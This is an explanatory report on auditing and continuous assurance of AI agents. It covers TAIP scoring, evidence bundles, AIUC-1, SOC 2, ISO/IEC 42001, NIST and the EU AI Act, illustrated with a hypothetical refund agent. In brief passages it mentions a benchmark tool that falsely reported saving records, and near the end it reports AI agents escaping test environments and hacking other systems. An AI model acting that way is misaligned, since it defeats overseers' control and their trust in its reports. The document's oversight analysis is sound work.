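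Technical frameworks collect evidence continuously but lack criteria for judging it. The Hybrid-DLT framework, by Andrea Pelosi and colleagues, stores evidence about AI systems in distributed ledgers, which are records that several parties maintain together. *Hybrid DLT as a data layer for real-time, data-intensive applications* (Canciani, Felicioli and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying design, in which members of a private network keep private ledgers and a notary that the public can audit helps to reveal tampering. The shop could use such a ledger to prove that 3% of large refunds in March lacked an approval, but the framework doesn't define an acceptable rate.

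A ledger, like a signed log, can hold a record that is unaltered but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that recorded the content of 3,413 web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of the 82, the software stopped reading at exactly its size limit.

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
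|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NIST framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Across governance, operations and audit, the thirteen frameworks received only one 4, which was Hybrid-DLT's score for operations. None scored above 2 for audit. The scoring rules partly explain the low audit scores. A framework with low scores for governance or operations can't get more than 2 for audit, and it needs a 4 on both to get a 4 for audit. These limits make sense, because software can't keep a verdict current without current evidence and clear thresholds. But they mean that a low audit score may reflect a weakness in governance or operations.

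The groups are only a rough guide. The paper groups SMACTR with the process-heavy frameworks in its text but with the principle-heavy ones in its table of scores. Its list of thirteen frameworks includes *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, but the table has a different framework in its place.

### How Trustworthy AI Posture works

The remedy that Lupo and colleagues propose is Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP). In cyber security, "posture" means the current state of an organisation's defences, which software monitors continuously. TAIP applies the same idea to claims about AI:

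1. Managers state a claim that they will answer for, such as "The refund agent pays only refunds that our rules allow."
2. The team breaks the claim into objectives, ties each one to a part of the system and a stage of its life, and lists the risks to it.
3. The team connects each risk to tests or monitoring tools that report success or failure.
4. Managers set weights and thresholds that reflect how much risk they accept.
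5. Software calculates the scores from the bottom up and compares each one with its threshold.
6. Software compares the score for the whole claim with a final set of limits, and reports green, amber or red.

The score for a test is the share of observations that succeeded. For a risk, an objective or a claim, it is the weighted average of the scores below it:

s(n) = Σ w_c · s(c), where the weights w_c sum to 1

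Part n of the claim passes if s(n) is at least its threshold, τ(n). The software repeats the calculation on a schedule or after an event such as a model update.

Verdicts on payments, privacy and other claims combine into a profile of the refund agent, and the profiles of all the shop's agents give its board a view of the whole organisation. In principle, the shop could share verdicts with its bank or a regulator. The policy is separate from the calculation, so the shop could change a threshold or apply another country's rules without rewriting the software.

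### The Copilot example, step by step

Lupo and colleagues demonstrate TAIP on a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and its own agent, PolicyHelper. Its board takes an Australian government guideline on protecting AI systems and governing their data, and derives from it the claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper protect data and resist attack throughout their lifecycle.

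The claim has two branches. Data protection, with a weight of 0.60, covers the risk that the agent shows people sensitive files. User interaction, with a weight of 0.40, covers the risk that someone manipulates the agent through prompt injection. Seven tests supply the evidence:

| Branch | What the test checks | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
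| Data protection | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Data protection | Logs capture Copilot interactions | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Data protection | Controls stop data from reaching outside AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| User interaction | The agent resists automated attacks before release | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| User interaction | Live protection against abusive prompts is on | 0.30 | 0.80 |
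| User interaction | Users need a second login step and an approved device | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The weighted averages are 0.85 for data protection and 0.77 for user interaction. Each branch needs 0.80, so data protection passes and user interaction fails. The score for the whole claim is

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

The board's threshold for the claim is also 0.80, so the verdict is "Green with Exceptions". The failed branch triggers compulsory repairs, and the managers can report that they comply with the guideline based on the data protection result.

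### What a green verdict can hide

In this example, three out of ten automated attacks on the agent succeeded. With the other scores unchanged, the verdict would stay green until about 39% of attacks succeeded. If all four data protection tests had perfect scores, it would stay green until 84% did. A firm could therefore offset its agent's failure against most attacks by labelling its files better.

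In another, clearer example from the paper, a claim depends on a single risk, which scores 0.90 and fails its threshold of 0.95. The claim is still rated green because the green band starts at 0.90.

Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can mask failures and rely on the "exceptions" label to keep them visible, which helps only if people read the label as well as the colour. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme for grading audits is stricter because it takes the lowest of three grades as the overall grade. Applying that rule to the two branches here would give 0.77, and the claim would fail.

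The score also omits uncertainty. If the tester made only ten attacks, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The firm in the example is fictional, so the example is no evidence that TAIP's verdicts predict real incidents.

Recording each result as a success or a failure hides its severity. A refund that is one cent too high and a refund of 5,000 euros to a thief would each count as one failure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing company Eticas converts each test result to a severity from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst one.

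Their example uses published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when it was shown no examples of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The average, 45%, doesn't show how quickly disclosures increased. On Eticas's scale, the three results have severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the model gets the lowest grade, E. The thresholds depend on the type of leak. Leaks of data that a user has entered reach the highest severity at 60% of trials, but leaks of training data reach it at 30%, because the people concerned may not know that the model holds their data.

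When an audit grades a system by its worst result, adding tests can lower the grade but never raise it, so a thorough auditor will tend to give lower grades than a careless one. Two auditors' grades are comparable only if they ran the same tests.

### Marking their own framework

Lupo and colleagues also scored their own framework, TAIP, on their scale and gave it 4 each for governance, operations and audit. They acknowledge that the scale could favour TAIP, and point to the scale's strict rules on evidence as a safeguard. Those rules limit how generously they can score but not what they choose to measure, and still leave room for judgement. For example, TAIP gets 4 for operations because it requires other tools to send their results in a set format, though it includes no ready-made connections to those tools.

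The scale measures readiness for automation more than the validity of the evidence. For operations, a continuous feed from a badly designed test can reach level 4, but a framework that relies on careful interviews can't get past level 2. One of the benchmark tools in earlier research reported saving records that it had never saved, and its reports would still have been suitable for such a feed. TAIP uses its test results as given and relies on others to check the tests.

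The levels also don't depend on whether a framework covers typical agent failures. A framework could reach level 4 on all three without including checks for lost approvals or forbidden sequences of steps. The review is therefore good evidence that older frameworks can't support continuous assurance by themselves, but weaker evidence about which of them would help an auditor most with the refund agent.

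*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of TAIP that fixes some of these problems. This version is working software in which managers can make part of a claim mandatory. If the Copilot firm had made the user-interaction part mandatory, the whole claim would have failed. Missing or outdated evidence now makes a mandatory part "inconclusive".

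They tried the software on 80 runs of RepoAudit, an agent that looks for bugs in code, with 40 runs on each of two models. When the model changed, the software withdrew the old evidence and reported that the verdict was inconclusive. After a policy change, it recalculated one verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 verdicts in at most 1.62 seconds. The experiment measured speed but did not test whether RepoAudit found the right bugs. Speed matters when programmers are waiting to merge code, but for the refund agent the slow part is finding out whether a refund was right.

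### Can continuous evidence cover fairness and ethics?

Software can check some measures of fairness. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) wrote fairness limits in a format that software can apply and tested them on a credit-scoring model and its 1,000 training records. In the training data, the ratio between men's and women's rates was 0.818, which passed the threshold of 0.80. The ratio between age groups was 0.286, which failed its threshold of 0.50.

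The paper also gives the rates for women and men as 35.16% and 27.68%. Their ratio is 0.787, which would have failed the 0.80 threshold for gender. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but they show how easily an unnoticed choice can decide an automatic verdict. People also had to choose that threshold and the 0.50 threshold for age. The format has a field for justifying each threshold, so an auditor can at least question the reason. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues accept that setting thresholds takes broader ethical judgement, which the software can't supply.

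Their checks run before a system is released, and monitoring fairness in live use is harder. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of fairness checks on running systems, explains that a monitor can easily measure the fairness of a finite series of outcomes, but needs assumptions about how the environment behaves to do the same for outcomes that continue indefinitely. The shop's software could report that approval rates were equal up to yesterday, but this wouldn't guarantee that they stay equal.

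Chance also causes false alarms. Suppose two groups of customers both have a true approval rate of 80%, and the shop receives 5,000 claims a month from one group and 100 from the other. The measured rates will differ by more than five percentage points in about one month in five, even though the agent treats both groups alike. Other measures need information the shop may never get. To check equal opportunity, it would have to know which refused claims were valid.

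For ethics, software can check whether the conditions behind an earlier decision still hold. If the shop decided to use the agent because customers could appeal to a person within two days, software can measure the wait every day. It can't determine whether two days is fair, or whether an agent should handle claims from recently bereaved customers at all. A fall in complaints might mean that the agent has improved or that customers have given up.

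In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues advise auditors to use interviews to find out what the metrics leave out. Evidence collected continuously could show when to repeat those interviews, for example after a sudden change in the number of appeals.

### The gap between obligations and actions

Koch and Wellbrock focus on individual actions. In April 2026, they selected fifteen research papers and nine official standards or frameworks as sources. Evaluation research measures what happened and governance documents define what should happen, but neither usually identifies where in the system someone can stop a particular action, or how to prove later that a rule was applied. They call this the "governance-to-action closure gap".

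Their example is a purchasing agent that may order only from approved suppliers. The agent reads an outdated record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved. The company has the right rule, but no check takes place when the order goes out. The refund agent fails in the same way if it pays into a bank account that changed after the customer's confirmation.

The review was deliberately selective, and for the ISO standards it relied mainly on public summaries because the full texts aren't freely available. It therefore shows more convincingly that the gap exists in well-known sources than that nobody has closed it.

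### Four questions for placing a rule

To decide where a rule belongs, Koch and Wellbrock ask whether software can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to decide, whether someone can step in early enough, and whether records can later show what happened. They call these observability, decidability, timeliness and attestability. The table applies them to two rules for the refund agent:

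| Question | Staff must approve refunds above 200 euros | Customers with similar claims must get equally good treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Can software observe the event before or as it happens? | Yes, the harness receives the payment request | Only partly, because one claim offers no comparison |
| Is the rule clear enough for software to decide? | Yes, once the shop has settled how to count split refunds | No, people disagree about which differences matter |
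| Can someone step in early enough? | Yes, before the money leaves | Rarely, because a pattern appears only over many claims |
| Can records later show what happened? | Yes, if they name the person who approved | Partly, if the shop keeps refusals, waiting times and questions |
| Where the rule belongs | A live check, with a later audit | Human judgement, with a later audit |

A rule is a candidate for a live check if the first three answers are yes. If one is no but good records exist, the rule belongs in a later audit. If nobody can observe or reconstruct the event, the shop has to deal with the risk in the design, for instance by not giving the agent a tool. A rule that depends on disputed values needs human judgement. Koch and Wellbrock reach the same conclusion about a rule that the purchasing agent must rank suppliers fairly.

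The questions can also help the shop split a vague rule such as "equally good treatment," which is too unclear for a live check. Software could check that every customer gets a reply within three days and alert staff on the second day, while people examine whether the replies are equally helpful.

Forcing a vague rule into a live check can do harm. In another version of the purchasing example, the software blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company legitimately needs in an emergency. The company doesn't get its goods, even though the agent breaks no rule.

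Koch and Wellbrock's test doesn't always give a single answer. Their formula assigns an unclear rule with good records to a later audit, but their written explanation may assign it to human judgement. They acknowledge that people could place the same rule differently and recommend testing how often people agree.

### Seven pieces of evidence for one action

For any action that changes something outside the agent, Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum action-evidence bundle with seven parts. For the 240-euro refund, it might contain:

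| Part of the bundle | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The refund agent, acting for customer service, with permission to request payments |
| Policy and decision | Version 3 of the approval rule, which told the harness to hold the payment |
| State before the action | The order price and earlier refunds, as they stood at that moment |
| Proposed action | A payment of 240 euros, with the order number and bank account |
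| Result of the check | Approval by a named employee, or the reason for an exception |
| Outside reference | The bank's transaction number |
| Link to the full run | The run's identifier and, where necessary, proof that the check ran |

The bundle overlaps with the five-part verdict of Nian and colleagues, but it is more specific about two things that matter in a dispute. The state before the action lets an auditor judge the decision by the information the system had at the time. The transaction number links the shop's record to the bank's.

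A system can produce every part of the bundle and still have a bad rule. If the shop's limit should have been 100 euros, the bundle would accurately document the wrong limit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that faithful documentation of human approvals and other controls doesn't prove that the controls are well designed or that people apply them correctly.

The bundle could also miss customers whom the agent wrongly turns away, because a refusal involves no payment and the shop might not create a bundle for it. To judge whether the agent treats customers fairly, the auditor needs the same evidence for refusals as for refunds. The shop could provide it by treating every refusal email as an action that requires a bundle.

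Koch and Wellbrock predict that complete bundles will make disputes cheaper to resolve and runs easier to reconstruct, but they haven't tested this. They say their example is a thought experiment.

### Continuous checks for agents that staff build themselves

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) addresses agents that office staff create without engineers. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, someone asked how anyone would notice if such an agent stopped working correctly and who would be told, but nobody knew.

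Under their proposal, the company first maps everything the agent depends on, such as its model, files, tools and permissions. From this map it derives a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that must hold before people rely on the agent. For the refund agent, the contract might require that the order database is reachable, that a test question retrieves the current returns policy, that the payment tool responds in the expected format, and that the agent has an owner. Software checks these conditions regularly and after changes, and reports any failure to the person responsible.

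Levy and Berger built a trial version as a customised chatbot and gave it six scenarios. In four, it correctly reported that the agent was not ready because of a missing source document, a missing output field, a tool error or the lack of an owner. In the other two, it correctly reported that there was too little evidence to decide. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the expected answers themselves, and they don't estimate how often the chatbot would miss faults or raise false alarms.

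TAIP scores a broad claim, while the readiness contract establishes only whether an agent is fit to run. An agent could meet every condition in the contract and still refuse valid refunds.

However, they share much of their method. In both, people set conditions in advance and require evidence from the actual system for each one. They repeat the checks on a schedule and after changes, and repair whatever fails. For the trial chatbot and in the later version of TAIP, missing evidence is also a reason to withhold a verdict. A shop could adopt these practices now, even with a spreadsheet and a weekly manual check.

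Running audits for many agents will be harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses using software to update safety arguments as new evidence arrives, and warns of too much data and a lack of common standards and tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most monitoring research offers individual safeguards without connecting them to requirements, pre-release tests and evidence for auditors. Automated auditors also need checking. Levy and Berger's auditing chatbot depends on a model and a platform that can change without notice, so it could develop the same faults as the agents it examines. They have published its instructions and test scenarios so that people can rerun them, but they have no automatic way to detect when the chatbot has stopped working properly.

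## What do current standards, certificates and laws ask of agents?

A supplier that wants to sell the shop a refund agent might offer it an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers an agent system; a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's controls over its information systems; and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI. Singapore's government has published guidance for agents, and the US standards institute NIST has started a programme to develop standards for them. Only the EU's AI Act is binding by itself, and its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A bank or customer can make the voluntary standards and guidance binding by writing them into a contract.

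### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for agentic AI on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It is voluntary guidance, and IMDA doesn't issue certificates for following it. It has four areas:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The shop considers what the agent can do, whether staff can undo it and how freely the agent decides, then limits its tools and access.
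2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The shop divides responsibilities among its staff and suppliers, chooses which actions need a person's approval, and regularly checks that this oversight still works.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** The shop builds in controls, tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** The shop informs users about the agent and their own responsibilities, and trains its employees to supervise it.

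IMDA's framework is written for agents, so it covers multi-step action directly. Version 1.5 adds a system's complexity and its use of third-party products to the factors in a risk assessment. It also distinguishes controls built into a system's structure or fixed rules from instructions in a prompt.

The fourth area covers the loss of staff skills, a risk that technical tests can't reveal. If the agent handles nearly every refund for two years, staff may no longer be able to judge a disputed claim or take over during a breakdown. IMDA calls this a loss of tradecraft and treats it as a threat to both business continuity and oversight.

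The framework is less useful for reaching a verdict. A supplier's statement that it "follows the Singapore framework" could mean many things, because much of the text lists considerations rather than pass marks. The shop's bank would first have to turn the parts it cares about into criteria, such as a maximum share of planted errors that staff may miss. The bank should also ask which version the supplier used, since IMDA describes the framework as a living document. More than 60 companies gave feedback on it between versions 1.0 and 1.5.

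### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a private standard for agent systems from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in the United States. AIUC included the full list of requirements with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas:

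| Area | Active requirements | What one of them means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent must not show one customer's data to another |
| Security | 10 | Outside specialists attack it, for example with hidden instructions |
| Safety | 12 | Outside specialists test whether it gives harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Controls stop it from making unauthorised tool calls |
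| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves important changes to the system |
| Society | 2 | The supplier guards against its use in cyberattacks |

AIUC treats at least five of the 51 requirements as optional, including one on flagging risky outputs for human review and one that lets users pause, stop or redirect the system. A certified agent may therefore not have a tested way for users to stop it.

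D003, on unsafe tool calls, is the requirement closest to the shop's main worry. AIUC divides the measures under each requirement into those a company should take and those it may take. For D003, the company should check each call before it runs, limit the rate and size of transactions, and log the calls. AIUC lists human approval of sensitive actions only as a measure the company may take.

AIUC applies this to an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The evidence is the agent's tool permissions, transaction limits and tool-call records, plus human approval if the company has selected that control. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The report lists the findings, repairs and remaining risk, and the company using the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

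A refund agent with a payment cap but no approval step could therefore get a certificate. If the bank wants assurance about approvals above 200 euros, the shop has to make sure the audit covers that control. None of the 51 requirements is specifically about whether an approved action goes through, which is where Deng and colleagues found that software lost decisions. There is also no separate requirement about allowed steps taken in a forbidden order. A good tester could cover both under tool calls, but that depends on the test plan.

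Under AIUC-1, agents should authenticate each other before they communicate, and a company may add a control that stops a helper agent from silently inheriting the permissions of the agent that called it. The standard covers fairness in much less detail. It lists bias as a harmful output, along with angry responses and offensive content, and monitoring for discriminatory patterns is an optional measure. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore weak evidence that an agent treats groups of customers equally.

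### Coding agents and quarterly revisions

The July 2026 release has detailed requirements for agents that write code. Requirement B010 covers the security of the code itself. For example, the agent should use established login libraries instead of writing its own, and check that a software package exists before including it. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name. Requirement A008 covers passwords and access keys, which the system should detect when a user pastes them into a prompt, keep out of generated code, and store securely if the agent needs them to connect to other services.

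These rules cover what the agent writes and which secrets it handles. For a coding agent that can also run its code, the requirements on tool calls and unauthorised actions matter just as much, because a program that follows every secure coding pattern can still delete the wrong database.

AIUC revises the AIUC-1 standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it. In its first-quarter 2026 update, AIUC merged a requirement to document change approvals into the accountability requirement, and a requirement to share transparency reports into the transparency requirement. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, but two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements. A buyer should ask which release an agent was certified against and which optional requirements and controls were in scope.

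Changes to the agent between audits are harder to deal with. Under AIUC-1, the company defines which changes need formal approval, and AIUC's examples include a new model, a material change to the main prompt and a change of 10% in test performance. Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls from 95% to 86%. That is below the example threshold, whether the 10% is measured in percentage points or relative to the original rate. But the error rate would nearly triple, from 5% to 14%, and at 10,000 refunds a month the shop would get 900 more of them wrong. For an agent that usually succeeds, a limit on the error rate would be more sensitive.

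### Who tests and who audits

Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. They cover resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, risks that the customer defines, invented information, and tool calls. AIUC runs these tests itself. Accredited external auditors assess the company's controls, and AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The certified company is also reassessed every year.

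Schellman, an American audit firm, became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, also offers the audit of operational controls, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and controls. Separating this audit from technical testing makes sense, because someone who is good at reviewing policies may not know how to trick an agent. But the auditor and the tester can both do their jobs and still miss a fault. The auditor might confirm that the shop has an approval procedure, and the tester that the agent never pays without approval, while neither notices that the harness drops one in ten approved refunds.

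KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to receive AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers only one product, an agentic platform called aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented information, content safety and prompt injection.

A large number of tests is reassuring only if readers also know how many failed. If 900 independent tests all passed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3%. If the tests were spread evenly over six kinds of failure, the bound for each kind would be 2%. Test results also go out of date. At 10,000 refunds a month, the refund agent would handle 30,000 between quarterly tests, and its model might change in that time.

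Since July 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assessments have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The trustmark, which may be all a buyer sees, makes certified suppliers easier to find, but the shop still has to connect the agent to its own payment system and set its own limits. AIUC likewise argues to financial regulators that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that the company using the agent remains accountable.

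### AIUC's commercial interest

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, is concerned that AIUC writes the standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and also sells insurance for AI agents. Each role can distort another, because selling certificates gives a company a reason to make them attainable, and selling insurance gives it a reason to emphasise the risks it covers.

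AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It says its advice to regulators is therefore vendor-neutral and that companies should be free to use another suitable framework. It also says certificates should inform the judgement of institutions and supervisors but never replace it. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could give many institutions the same false confidence.

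That is a fair answer to the charge of steering regulators towards its own product, but the certification still has a conflict of interest. External auditors assess the controls, which helps. However, AIUC reviews the results of its own technical tests before it decides on the certificate.

Insurance could also make the tests stricter. If AIUC had to share the cost when a certified agent paid thousands of wrong refunds, it would lose money by certifying bad agents. The strength of this incentive depends on whether certified companies buy the policies and who bears the losses under them. It also works only for losses that someone can claim. Customers will rarely sue when an agent wrongly refuses them 30 euros, so an insurer has little financial reason to look for such cases.

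Zeltser expects AIUC-1 to develop as earlier certificates did, with auditors competing, vendors learning and buyers becoming more careful over several cycles. He thinks the standard is at the start of that process. Until there is a longer record, the best evidence of a certificate's value would come from comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified agents that do similar work.

### What a SOC 2 report says about an agent

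Many software suppliers already have a SOC 2 report. This is an independent accountant's attestation report on a company's controls over its information systems, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

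An ordinary report on the refund agent's supplier might show that former employees lose their access promptly, that someone reviews changes to the software and that the company keeps its logs. These controls matter for an agent too, because a thief with an administrator's password could raise the payment limit even if the model behaves well.

The report doesn't normally show how often the agent pays the right amount, whether it follows instructions hidden in a PDF, or whether it treats customers alike. The report could show more of this if the supplier included processing integrity, meaning that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The supplier could then describe the approval of refunds above 200 euros as a control, and the accountant would test it. If the accountant checked 25 random refunds and found no exceptions, the true failure rate could still be as high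 as about 11%.

The shop should first check whether the report's description of the system includes the agent. A supplier that added an agent to its product last month can still hold a valid report on the older software. The shop should also look for controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. If the supplier assumes that the shop reviews its own approval settings, a clean report does not show whether the shop does.

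The AICPA is now updating both parts of this scheme. It is consulting on the criteria for judging controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November 2026, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria for controls to take account of technologies such as AI. Better descriptions could help buyers even if the tests stayed the same, because a company that has to describe its agents would find it harder to leave one out unnoticed.

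### The partnership between AICPA and AIUC

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

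SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other well. SOC 2 examinations are carried out by an established profession with rules on evidence and independence, and they cover the ordinary computer systems around the agent. AIUC-1 adds requirements written for agents, along with test attacks and tool-call tests that an ordinary SOC 2 examination lacks. Combining the two could also spare a supplier from showing the same access records to two sets of auditors.

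"Comprehensive" still overstates what the new offering covers. If it uses the two sets of criteria as they stand, human approval remains an optional measure and fairness a minor one. A review of "business risk" may also miss harm to customers. For example, a refund agent that rejects valid claims from people who write poorly may save the company money.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

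ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 as an international standard for managing AI. It is voluntary and applies to an organisation. The organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, regular reviews by top management and a way to correct problems. Independent bodies certify organisations against the standard. In the United States, ANAB began accrediting these bodies in September 2024, according to Sensiba.

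The certificate shows that the company manages AI as the standard requires, not that any particular agent behaves well. Suppose the supplier checks refunds every month, finds that 5% are wrong, reports the rate to management and starts a project to reduce it. This could be good evidence of a working management system, even with that error rate. A different supplier might have an excellent agent and fail the audit because nobody reviewed the risks or kept records.

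An audit against the standard can still find weaknesses that no test of the agent would. An auditor might discover that nobody is responsible for the refund agent, that its risk assessment was done before it could make payments, or that customers' complaints never reach the developers. But the company must decide for itself which controls the risks of multi-step action require. The standard's requirements cover how the company chooses and maintains controls, so they don't specify the order in which an agent must change bank details, get them confirmed and pay.

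KPMG's announcement mentions a recent ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how the firm manages AI, as well as the AIUC-1 certificate, which covers one platform. A buyer of some other KPMG agent could take some assurance from the ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but not from the AIUC-1 certificate.

### NIST's agent initiative

In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for agent standards. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the programme aims to help agents act securely for their users and work with other systems, and to secure American dominance in the technology. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-developed standards, with American leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agent security and identity.

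NIST's agent initiative began with consultations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST asked for comments on securing agents by 9 March, contributions to sessions on barriers to adopting AI by 20 March, and comments on a paper about agents' identity by 2 April. These consultations didn't create requirements that a supplier could meet or an auditor could test, so a supplier's claim to "comply with NIST's agent initiative" means very little.

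The work on identity could still matter a great deal for audits. If a payment request included a standard, verifiable statement of which agent made it and for whom, the shop's bank could check the agent's authority without learning how each supplier names its agents. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, because such standards may later influence procurement and supervision. The initiative's stated aims are mostly security and interoperability, so guidance on fairness to customers, or on whether a company should delegate a decision to an agent at all, would have to come from elsewhere, such as NIST's general risk management framework.

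### The EU AI Act's rules for models

The EU AI Act imposes duties that depend on what a company supplies and how others use it. The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, but it has no separate category for them. The refund agent can therefore fall under one set of rules for its model and another for its use.

The EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model to document it and give information to companies that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the models against theft and tampering; and report serious incidents.

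Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). This gives the model rules a stronger check than any of the voluntary instruments have. But the model's provider doesn't control the shop's harness, so the provider could meet all its duties even if the shop's software loses approvals.

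### High-risk systems and the postponement

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering a whole workflow. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. Deciding on refunds isn't among the listed uses, so the refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Its supplier would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The hiring agent that searches, scores and invites applicants would be high-risk.

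The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, write technical documentation, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security. The system must log events automatically, and people must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties apply to agents but aren't specific to them. The logging duty doesn't explicitly require a log to show who approved an interview list, and the oversight duty doesn't specify which of the agent's steps need human oversight. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if a rejected applicant complains after eight months.

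For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party check, although a false declaration has legal consequences. A company can also become a provider without building anything. If its staff use a general office agent to rank job applicants, they may have changed its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, in which case the company takes on the provider's duties. Because these agents can do almost any office task, this could happen without the legal department knowing.

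None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A hiring agent in use today must still comply with discrimination and data protection laws, but until December 2027 the Act does not require its provider to keep the logs and documents that would make a violation easier to prove.

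Technical standards are meant to spell out the Act's general duties. Modulos, which sells compliance software, notes that the EU's Official Journal cited one of them, EN 18286:2026, on 14 October 2026. After such a citation, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286 is about a provider's quality management system, so like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the organisation more than the agent's actions.

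### Are tests exempt?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

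The exemption covers research, testing and development of a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.

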